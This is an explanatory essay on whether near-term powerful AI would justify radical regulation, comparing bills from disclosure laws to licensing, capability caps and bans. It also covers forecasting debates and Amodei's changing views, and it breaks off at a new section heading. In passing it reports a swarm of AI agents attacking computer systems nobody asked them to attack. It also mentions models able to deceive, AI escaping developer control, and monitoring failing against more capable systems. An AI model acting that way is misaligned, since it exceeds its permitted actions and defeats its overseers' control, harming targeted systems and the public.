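# Would powerful AI in the near term justify radical regulation?

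## What counts as incremental and what counts as radical regulation

AI regulation consists of the laws, official orders and formal commitments that govern how people build, release and use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with particular uses, such as software that screens loan applicants or chatbots that talk to children. A newer and smaller part deals with the most capable general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the very large-scale harm they might do. For example, they might help someone make a biological weapon, be used in a cyberattack on a power grid, or become impossible for their developers to control. Proposals for this newer part range from requiring developers to publish a safety plan to permanently banning the building of certain systems.

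How strictly AI should be regulated depends heavily on one's world model, meaning one's beliefs about how fast AI will advance, how quickly it will spread and what it will be able to do. Some people expect powerful near-term AI, which would match or exceed top human experts at most cognitive work and arrive within a few years. They will probably want stricter rules than people who expect several decades of gradual improvement. To judge whether they are right, it helps to know how the stricter rules differ from the milder ones that several legislatures have already passed.

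### Models, compute and the present regulators

A model is software whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well on vast amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. That definition is too loose for a statute, so lawmakers usually use a measure of compute, the computing power that goes into training or running a model. The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training.

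Compute is easy to measure in advance but only roughly tracks what a model can do, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations. Under the July bill, a Commerce Department official would review the threshold at least every two years, taking such efficiency gains into account, but could only raise it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

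An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Most leading American models are closed, meaning the company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. A regulator can order a company to switch off a closed model but can't retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The European Union's AI Act covers frontier models, among many other things. The US federal government has relied on requests and agreements. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive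 order that invites developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, as two members of Congress described it in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The federal body with technical expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department.

### Nine measures, from mildest to strictest

| Measure | What it does | Example | Status in December 2026 |
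|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish their safety plans and reports on new models | California's SB 53 | Law |
| Incident reporting | Developers tell an authority when something goes badly wrong | New York's RAISE Act | Law |
| Audits | Outsiders check the developer's models or its compliance | EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code under a binding law |
| Mandatory testing | Developers hand models to the government for tests before release | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill |
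| Power to block a release | Officials can stop a particular model that they find dangerous | FRONTIER Act | House bill |
| Licensing | No model goes out without prior approval | MONITOR Act | Senate bill |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | Officials set how fast models may improve | SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft |
| Moratorium | Development stops until further notice | California's SB 11 | State bill |
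| Permanent ban | Nobody may ever build a certain class of system | Sanders's superintelligence bill | Senate bill |

Incremental regulation, also called moderate regulation, covers the first four rows. It leaves developers free to build and release models but requires them to disclose, report, test or accept audits. Radical regulation lets a government forbid, cap or halt the building or release of AI models, and ranges from licensing to an international ban. The power to block a single model is a borderline case, because officials can halt a model but developers may proceed unless officials intervene.

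Bills usually combine provisions from several rows of the table. The FRONTIER Act, for example, provides for disclosure, incident reporting and audits as well as the blocking power. The table places each bill by its strictest or most distinctive provision.

### The milder measures

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline. Companies that break either law face a fine, and neither law creates a procedure for stopping a model.

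The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is voluntary. Companies sign it to show that they meet duties the AI Act imposes on them anyway. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories commit to a risk framework, to reporting serious incidents and, in most cases, to letting independent outsiders evaluate the model. The AI Act is tougher than the Code, since it lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that refuses.

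Mandatory testing is the strictest measure that still counts as incremental. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a September 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, to make developers above a compute threshold submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market. The Energy Department would run the programme and would have 90 days to set it up, according to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Congress has not enacted the bill. Such a rule is mild if developers may still sell a model that fails, since it then only produces information, but it amounts to licensing if they may not.

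### The power to block a release

The FRONTIER Act shows in most detail how a blocking power might work. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the July version, which sorts companies into tiers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer would publish a report with each new model. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a company would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor with a federal licence and access to the company's unredacted records. (The licence here belongs to the assessor. The model needs none.)

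The assessor judges whether the company has reduced "catastrophic risk" far enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon in ways that are not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

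If the assessor finds such a risk present or impending, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day. The blocking power is a conditional rule, meaning that lawmakers write it in advance and it takes effect only when a stated trigger occurs.

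LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925*, lists the original FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the July version would have overridden closely related state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, while the new version leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

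The draft bill that the AI company Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, belongs in the same category as the FRONTIER Act but is less radical. Its thresholds are nearly identical. It would apply when there is an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, could take payment from the laboratories they evaluate, and would report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The main difference is that under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary issues the order and a court may review it afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft a judge in Washington would issue it, according to The News International's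 *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. A law that names the one situation in which officials may act can also stop them from acting in any other. The argument is fair, but it also applies in part to the July FRONTIER Act, which would have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal authority to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would rewrite part of the draft after the criticism.

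Several other proposals fall at this point on the scale. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). It would also authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). In the Senate, the majority leader, John Thune, has been negotiating with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care, meaning an obligation to design products so as to prevent catastrophe. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) relayed those terms from Reuters in September, before the senators had published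 any text.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is harder to classify. Its name is misleading: *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. President Trump and the companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026 as a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). These commitments match the third row of the table, audits, but lack the force of law. Federal control may already go further in practice. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act, which would require approval for every advanced model, would in effect formalise what the administration does now.

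### Licences, limits and bans

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a release that Targeted News Service carried. Moving from a blocking power to a licence is a larger step than it may look. Both can keep a model off the market, but a licence reverses what happens when nobody acts. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can release a model unless the Secretary finds a reason to stop it, whereas under the MONITOR Act the developer must wait for the regulator's approval. An overworked or ill-informed regulator therefore lets dangerous models through under the FRONTIER Act and holds up harmless ones under the MONITOR Act.

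The SAFE AI Act, from Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy, is stricter still. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, and the bill would include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

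Hashim and colleagues compared the three bills and judged SAFE the strongest. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who tests the models and against what standard. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent organisations, while SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies release them or even use them internally. SAFE would also require models to meet government standards, whereas FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. Under SAFE, developers would also be liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended.

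SAFE is the only one of the three bills that addresses the speed of AI development. CAISI could require a company to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs used to build frontier models, and to keep a set level of human oversight over the work. These powers are aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. Hashim and colleagues interpret them as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency orders would be available almost immediately.

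SB 27, a California bill of 7 December, would do something similar more mechanically. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two measures that would apply from April 2027 to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. The first would cap the share of its compute that a company may devote to that research. The second would impose a waiting period after the last change to a model's weights, during which the company could test the model and sell access to it but could not use it to automate the development of its successors. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsoring organisations.

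On the same day, another California bill, SB 11, proposed an outright moratorium. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions it in passing in *RTFB* while reviewing SB 27.

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled on 23 September 2026 is near the top of the scale. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which usually means AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A licensing office could approve a system that passed its safety tests, but a permanent ban would keep superintelligence illegal whatever the tests showed. Only proposals for an international treaty go further, because they would extend such limits beyond one country.

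None of the federal bills has become law, and little time remains to pass them. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

The scale ranks measures by how much they restrict developers. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, use a different test in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is abnormal enough to justify "extraordinary" government action, and they wanted to pin the word down. They treat it as a matter of degree, with three marks:

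- The intervention is precautionary. It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate, before anyone has demonstrated it, and it is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive remedy exists.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, for example a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal governance and relies on unilateral authority, such as an emergency declaration or an executive order.

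An intervention need not show all three, but the more it shows, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary evaluation before release fairly low on this scale. They think it could even give defenders time to prepare, which would improve the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Licensing and limits on open-weight models come much higher. They think a government would end up needing both if it seriously pursued nonproliferation, which means preventing harm by keeping a dangerous capability out of most people's hands. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences and its ability to recover, whoever holds the capability. They prefer it because they fear overreach, which is regulation that does more harm than it prevents.

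The emergency order in the July FRONTIER Act is narrowly precautionary. The Secretary acts before the harm, but a final order requires a written finding that a catastrophe is present or impending. Whether the order burdens the wrong people depends on the danger. An order meant to stop a stranger from using the model to make a weapon restricts a company for what somebody else might do, whereas one meant to stop the model from escaping its developer's control holds the company responsible for its own product. The process would mostly be normal governance, since Congress would have passed the law, officials would write the detailed rules after public comment, and a court could review each order. Only the provisional order, which needs no advance notice in urgent cases, looks much like an emergency decree.

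The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth are far more precautionary. CAISI could impose them on a company whose models have hurt nobody, based only on a forecast. The burden falls on the right party more often than under FRONTIER, because a laboratory is responsible for automated research that gets out of control inside it. But the public would also wait longer for useful systems. Congress would again have acted in the ordinary way, but it would have left the most important decision, what rate of growth is too fast, to an agency.

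By this standard, how strict a regulation is does not determine how extraordinary it is. A licensing system that Congress enacts after hearings and votes bypasses less of normal government than an informal approval system that the White House runs without a statute, even if a company notices little difference. If Hashim and colleagues are right about current practice, the MONITOR Act would make federal control of AI more formal and, by Kapoor and Narayanan's third mark, less extraordinary.

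### Radical by the standards of which year?

Neither test gives a fixed answer to what counts as politically radical, because the politics have moved quickly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recommended licensing to a Senate committee in May 2023, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal included it in an outline that September. But licensing stayed at the edge of the debate, and the bill the two senators wrote in 2025 was built around testing. California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans, audits and the ability to shut a model down. Its opponents treated it as drastic, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. By July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House were proposing a shutdown requirement for the whole country.

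The change within 2026 was faster still. On 4 June Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have required risk plans and incident reports from large developers, had CAISI write voluntary standards, and overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Seven weeks later the same two representatives had a bill that included emergency orders. By December there was a Senate bill for licensing, and none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable."

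Campaigners now want much more than disclosure as a minimum. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations said the least they would expect was binding, government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The signatories included Consumer Reports and Common Cause, which do not specialise in AI.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says that a year earlier SB 27 would have been far outside the Overton window, the range of positions a politician can take without seeming extreme. He would not have endorsed such a bill then, for fear that officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively. He says he endorses it now because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

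## The argument that moderate rules suit only slow progress

Many supporters of strict rules reason much as Mowshowitz does. They think that disclosure and incident reporting look adequate only to someone who expects slow progress, and that anyone who expects much more powerful AI within a few years should want licensing, caps or bans. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. AI far more powerful than today's may arrive within a few years.
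2. Such AI would make severe harm possible, of a kind that is hard to reverse.
3. Governments that start with moderate rules could not tighten them in time.
4. Radical measures would reduce the harm.
5. Radical measures would cost less than the harm they avert.

If all five premises are true, governments should adopt radical measures before the danger arrives, but the argument fails if any one is false. For example, a government that could tighten its rules within weeks could wait, and a ban that only moved the work to another country would be pointless.

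Only the first premise is a forecast about speed. The other four together support a conditional: if powerful AI is coming soon, governments should regulate it radically. Someone who expects slow progress can accept this conditional and still oppose radical regulation, while someone who expects powerful AI soon can reject it because they think a licensing office would do no good.

The argument also makes a prediction about people. If moderate rules suit only slow progress, then nobody who expects powerful AI soon should be content with moderate rules. (It does not follow that people who expect slow progress should be content with them. A technology that spreads slowly can still do harm that calls for strict laws.)

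### Two world models

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, argued that the most urgent disputes about AI policy are really disputes about whether AI is normal. The word comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They think AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world greatly but took decades. Before a new capability affects society, companies have to build products, users have to learn them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene.

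"Slow progress" is a slightly misleading name for this view. In September 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that they do not expect capabilities to stall. They expect gradual effects even if capabilities improve quickly, because most obstacles lie outside the AI system and a better model does not remove them. For the same reason they doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, although they admit that achieving it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

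The best-known statement of the rival world model is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also published in April 2025. They later replied to Kapoor and Narayanan in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years and to gain abilities that make today's estimates of its limits irrelevant. They think the boldest users set the pace of adoption and the cautious ones hardly matter. Their scenario needs only the AI laboratories, the government and the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to trust a model, but a laboratory can use its own model for research straight away.

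The two models lead to different expectations about law. Thompson points out that new technologies normally go through a period of chaos before regulation catches up, as American meatpacking and coal mining did. Moderate rules fit that history, since lawmakers can collect accident reports and legislate once they understand the problem. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement doubts there will be time to do this.

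### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by Kapoor, Narayanan, three people who wrote *AI 2027*, and Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the others together. Its argument depends on the concept of strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, but faster and more cheaply.

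Kapoor and Narayanan grant that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all. In that case, they write, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". *AI 2027* grants that AI is a normal technology until it gets close to strong AGI. Both outlooks therefore depend on whether strong AGI arrives soon.

They disagreed about when strong AGI would arrive. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, somewhat later than they had thought in April. Kapoor and Narayanan gave no date, but expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They also thought that nobody could build strong AGI in a laboratory by making current models larger, because it would have to learn from long experience in the real world.

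The concession covers less than the full conditional. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early strong AGI would overturn their framework, but they do not say that governments should then license or ban anything. What the two camps do endorse together is a list of policies that they consider sensible whatever happens:

- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and should publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe.
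- Independent auditors should evaluate systems both during training and at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers should have stronger protection, and outside researchers should have a "safe harbour", meaning legal protection for testing models.
- Governments should hire technical experts, follow the industry closely and help to evaluate models, above all where national security is at stake.
- Nobody should give present AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
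- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning that its behaviour may not match what its developers intended, and should fund research on the problem.
- Useful AI should spread through the economy, partly because defenders can use it too.
- Governments should watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which a company's AI improves itself rapidly without outsiders knowing.

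The list contains no licensing, no cap on compute or capabilities, no power to block a release and no moratorium. Almost all of its requirements for developers involve disclosure, reporting or audits, the mildest rows of the scale. The rule about critical systems is a prohibition, but it limits where people may use AI and leaves developers free to build and release it.

Three people who expect superintelligence signed the list of moderate rules, but they signed it as a minimum, so their signatures are weaker evidence against the argument than they first seem. Lifland has since backed SB 27, which includes a cap on research compute, and in July 2026 Kokotajlo's team published a plan for the United States and China to limit AI capabilities jointly. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect people who foresee superintelligence soon to want stronger rules. In their newsletter, they warned that even the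 easy policies would be hard to achieve, and that if those fail, the "much more radical measures" such people want have little chance.

The AI Futures Project describes the other camp as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". The two camps disagree when a measure that reduces one danger makes another worse or slows the economy. In most such cases, Kapoor and Narayanan would put ordinary harms and benefits first. They argued in their original essay that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The AI Futures Project would weigh the same cases on the assumption that AI could be the greatest challenge humanity has faced.

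### Speed as the hidden assumption

The legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026) conclude in *Radical Optionality* that support for laissez-faire also usually rests, at least tacitly, on doubt about how capable AI will become. They compare AI with nuclear technology. One can respectably argue that governments overregulated nuclear power stations, but almost nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI comes to have comparable military uses, governments will not leave it entirely to the market either.

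The comparison refutes laissez-faire for anyone who expects such AI, but it establishes only that some regulation will be necessary, as Winter and Bullock themselves say. They oppose a licensing regime now. They argue that governments have a poor record of predicting technology and that rules are hard to change once in place. They would rather spend heavily on expertise, information and legal powers so that a government could act well later. Yet they accept that strict rules could become "both necessary and politically inevitable" if transformative AI, which they compare to the industrial revolution, were imminent and dire risks were appearing. They therefore accept that powerful AI in the near term could justify radical regulation, but only if dire risks were also appearing.

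Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write *AI 2027*, complained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026) that nobody had a plan in case powerful AI turned out to be real. He said the existing suggestions were all things like "regulate a little more" or "regulate a little less". He argued that this would not be enough, because events may move too quickly for governments to react, and a government that does react still needs to know what outcome it is aiming for.

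Alexander calls preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets". But he thinks radical measures would do less harm if his forecast is right, because even a deliberately slowed version of such powerful AI would bring cures for cancer by 2035 and faster growth than today's optimists hope for. The fifth premise is therefore easier to defend if the first is true. Alexander also accepts that he is "wrong about everything" if AI is heading only for a few impressive innovations in the 2040s.

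### Amodei's change of position

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has moved a long way towards strict regulation in under two years and has explained most of the steps in public essays.

| Date | What he asked for | Main reason he gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Disclosure of safety procedures and tests, and reports of serious incidents | Nobody could yet tell what form the dangers would take |
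| June 2026 | Mandatory testing, with government power to block a release | A new model had shown that AI was a real danger to cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | A slower pace, which companies and democratic governments would agree on | AI was speeding up AI research, and a group of AI agents had run out of control |
| November 2026 | A legal "speed limit" on self-improvement, and power to block training as well as release | Progress was getting faster still, which made the trade-offs harder |

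In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to airliners. Aviation regulators test aircraft and can ground them, and he wanted the same for AI in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He decided the time for this had come because of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. He added that the most powerful systems might soon be more like nuclear material than airliners, and that even stricter rules might then be necessary.

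In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. But by September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that "we must slow the pace". His reasons were that recursive self-improvement had begun in earnest that summer and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

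He still thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could not deceive or plan well enough for researchers to learn anything from them about controlling dangerous AI. Present models can do both well enough for this research, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them would greatly reduce the risk. On this view, the value of slowing down depends on when a government does it.

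In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), from 30 November, Amodei again rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, but the law he proposes would be radical by the definition used here. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that it would let the government block a frontier model's training and internal use as well as its release. It would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. To address the problem of China, Amodei would combine these limits with strict controls on chips, remote access to data centres and stolen model weights.

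Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a large commercial interest in how AI is regulated. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that slow every company down tend to keep the leader ahead. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% when Amodei published the November essay (Parekh, 2026, *AI*, citing Reuters), so investors apparently did not expect his plan to hurt the company. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, which left it to a judge to block models, was weaker than what Amodei's essays proposed.

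However, Anthropic has slowed some of its own work before any law required it to. It has postponed training its next model from November to at least January. It also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, a delay that Amodei said could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait is modest, though, compared with the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. Karpf, a long-standing critic of the industry, also wants outside regulation but objects to letting companies like Anthropic design and police it. Amodei's interest is a good reason to examine the details of his proposals closely, but it has little bearing on whether the five premises are true.

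His history fits the argument less neatly than the table may suggest. In the June essay he recalls that he and others strongly suspected, years earlier, that AI would soon reshape all of policy, yet in 2025 he asked only for transparency. One reason he gives is that early rules might have missed the real dangers, as he says Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules have tended to do. With a fixed list of requirements, most of the effort can easily go to things that turn out to matter little. The other reason is that transparency "felt like all that was possible" politically.

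So a person can expect very fast progress and still support moderate rules for now. Between 2025 and 2026 Amodei became more worried about speed, but also came to think regulators now knew what to test for. The second change concerns whether strict rules would work, which is the fourth premise.

### People who do not fit the pattern

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is a harder case for the argument, because he expected superintelligence and resisted strong regulation on principle. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, recorded in September 2025, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. He also called the use of AI for biological weapons "a real threat model, obviously". Still, he thought most proposals for governing AI were premature.

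Ball's main reason was path dependency, the tendency of an early choice to restrict later ones. He said nobody yet knew whether AI companies would come to resemble utilities or Standard Oil, the oil monopoly of the late nineteenth century. A law written before anyone knew might target rogue AI when the greater danger was concentrated power, regulate models by their training compute when it should regulate companies, or give authority to an agency that the industry would capture. Such a law could bring about the kind of world it was meant to prevent.

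Ball's clearest example is open-weight models. He imagined an AI company worth $50 trillion and considered it a serious threat to other people's independence. If many people can build and run powerful models, no single company has so much power over everyone else. A licensing system might remove that protection, although Ball admitted that open models could also turn out to be terrible.

He also worried about enforcement, arguing that a government would have to intrude massively into private life to be certain of stopping a malicious person from building a dangerous open model. He preferred several imperfect barriers, such as intelligence work, checks on orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring for outbreaks, and accepted that a few determined people might get past one of them.

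Ball's forecast is looser than the first premise requires, since 20 years is much longer than "a few years". He has also changed his views in response to evidence, opposing SB 1047 in 2024 but supporting SB 53 in 2025, after new "reasoning" models had impressed him. But shorter timelines would not obviously answer his objections. If superintelligence were three years away, a badly designed licensing system would have less time to become entrenched, but it would be in force during the most important years, and legislators would have less time to find the mistake.

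Some people reach a similar position because of rivalry between countries. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, rejects Kapoor and Narayanan's picture of AI as a mere tool but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right. It argues that because AI is so powerful, it is especially dangerous for the United States and its allies to slow their defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. Amodei shares the worry about adversaries but thinks that export controls can make room for a slower pace.

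Not everyone who expects gradual change favours moderate rules, either. Thompson finds the slow view of the labour market convincing, citing ordinary growth and low unemployment, but still thinks AI's dangers in biology and cybersecurity justify extraordinary government action. These views are consistent, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that their economic case and their safety case are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other.

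Asad Ramzanali, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, departs further from the pattern in his talk *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*. He agrees that AI is a normal technology and wants strict rules for that reason. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the market for the computing services that AI developers rent, and can favour their own AI products or partners. Governments regulated the prices of railways, which once carried 90% of coal. For AI, Ramzanali suggests requiring the big providers to treat all customers equally and let their systems work with rivals' systems, and breaking up the companies if that fails.

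These measures could cost a company far more than a safety report would. They are not radical in the sense used here, because nobody would lose the right to build or release a model. But they show that the claim that slow progress calls for only light regulation is a separate one, and doubtful. How much regulation AI needs depends partly on which harms one has in mind, and some of them, such as those from market power, can arise without superintelligence.

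### What divides people who expect powerful AI soon

Even if everyone agreed that powerful AI would arrive within three years, the dispute over malicious use would continue almost unchanged, because Kapoor and Narayanan do not rely on slow adoption there. They wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They object that strict rules would achieve little and have large downsides. Rival developers can match frontier capabilities within months, so restricting the leading models would provide only a few months of safety. To provide more, a government would need ever stricter controls, perhaps even on where researchers may travel. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of strict rules to say where they would stop.

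This disagreement is about the fourth and fifth premises, that radical measures would work and that their benefits would justify their drawbacks. Ball disagrees with supporters of strict rules about the same two premises. People who expect powerful AI soon also disagree about the third premise, though that premise depends more on when powerful AI arrives. Winter and Bullock think a well-prepared government could wait for better evidence, but they estimate that preparing would take years. If powerful AI is only two years away, there is little time for their strategy.

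Loss of control is different, because here the two sides disagree about the second premise, the severity of the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan think that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, and that this is not especially hard. The AI Futures Project agrees that controls such as monitoring may work while AI is close to human level, but expects them to fail against something much more capable. It also says that strengthening defences may not help if the defenders' own AI is misaligned too. The disagreement depends heavily on what sort of AI one has in mind. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their framework would fail if strong AGI came early, so they could hardly use it to show that such AI would be easy to control.

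## How fast AI is advancing, and whether law can keep pace

If the arrival of strong AGI would overturn even the sceptics' framework, much depends on when it arrives. The first premise is that far more powerful AI may arrive within a few years. The third is that governments could not tighten moderate rules in time, which depends on how fast AI advances compared with law. "Fast" can mean several things in this debate, and different meanings matter to different rules.

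| What "fast" can mean | Rules for which it matters most |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives early | Anything that takes years to set up, such as a licensing office or a treaty |
| Models improve at a high rate | Rules with a fixed number or date in them, such as compute thresholds, and limits on the growth of capabilities |
| Models already have a high level of capability | Testing, licensing and the power to block a release |
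| AI spreads quickly through the economy | Rules on particular uses, such as hiring or medicine, and policy on jobs |

AI can advance quickly in one way and slowly in another. Models that improve very quickly could still be harmless if they started from a low level, and a model that could help design a pathogen would be dangerous even if progress stopped tomorrow. Slow adoption is a reason to worry less about jobs, but it has almost no bearing on what an AI system does inside the laboratory that built it.

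### The length of tasks that AI can do

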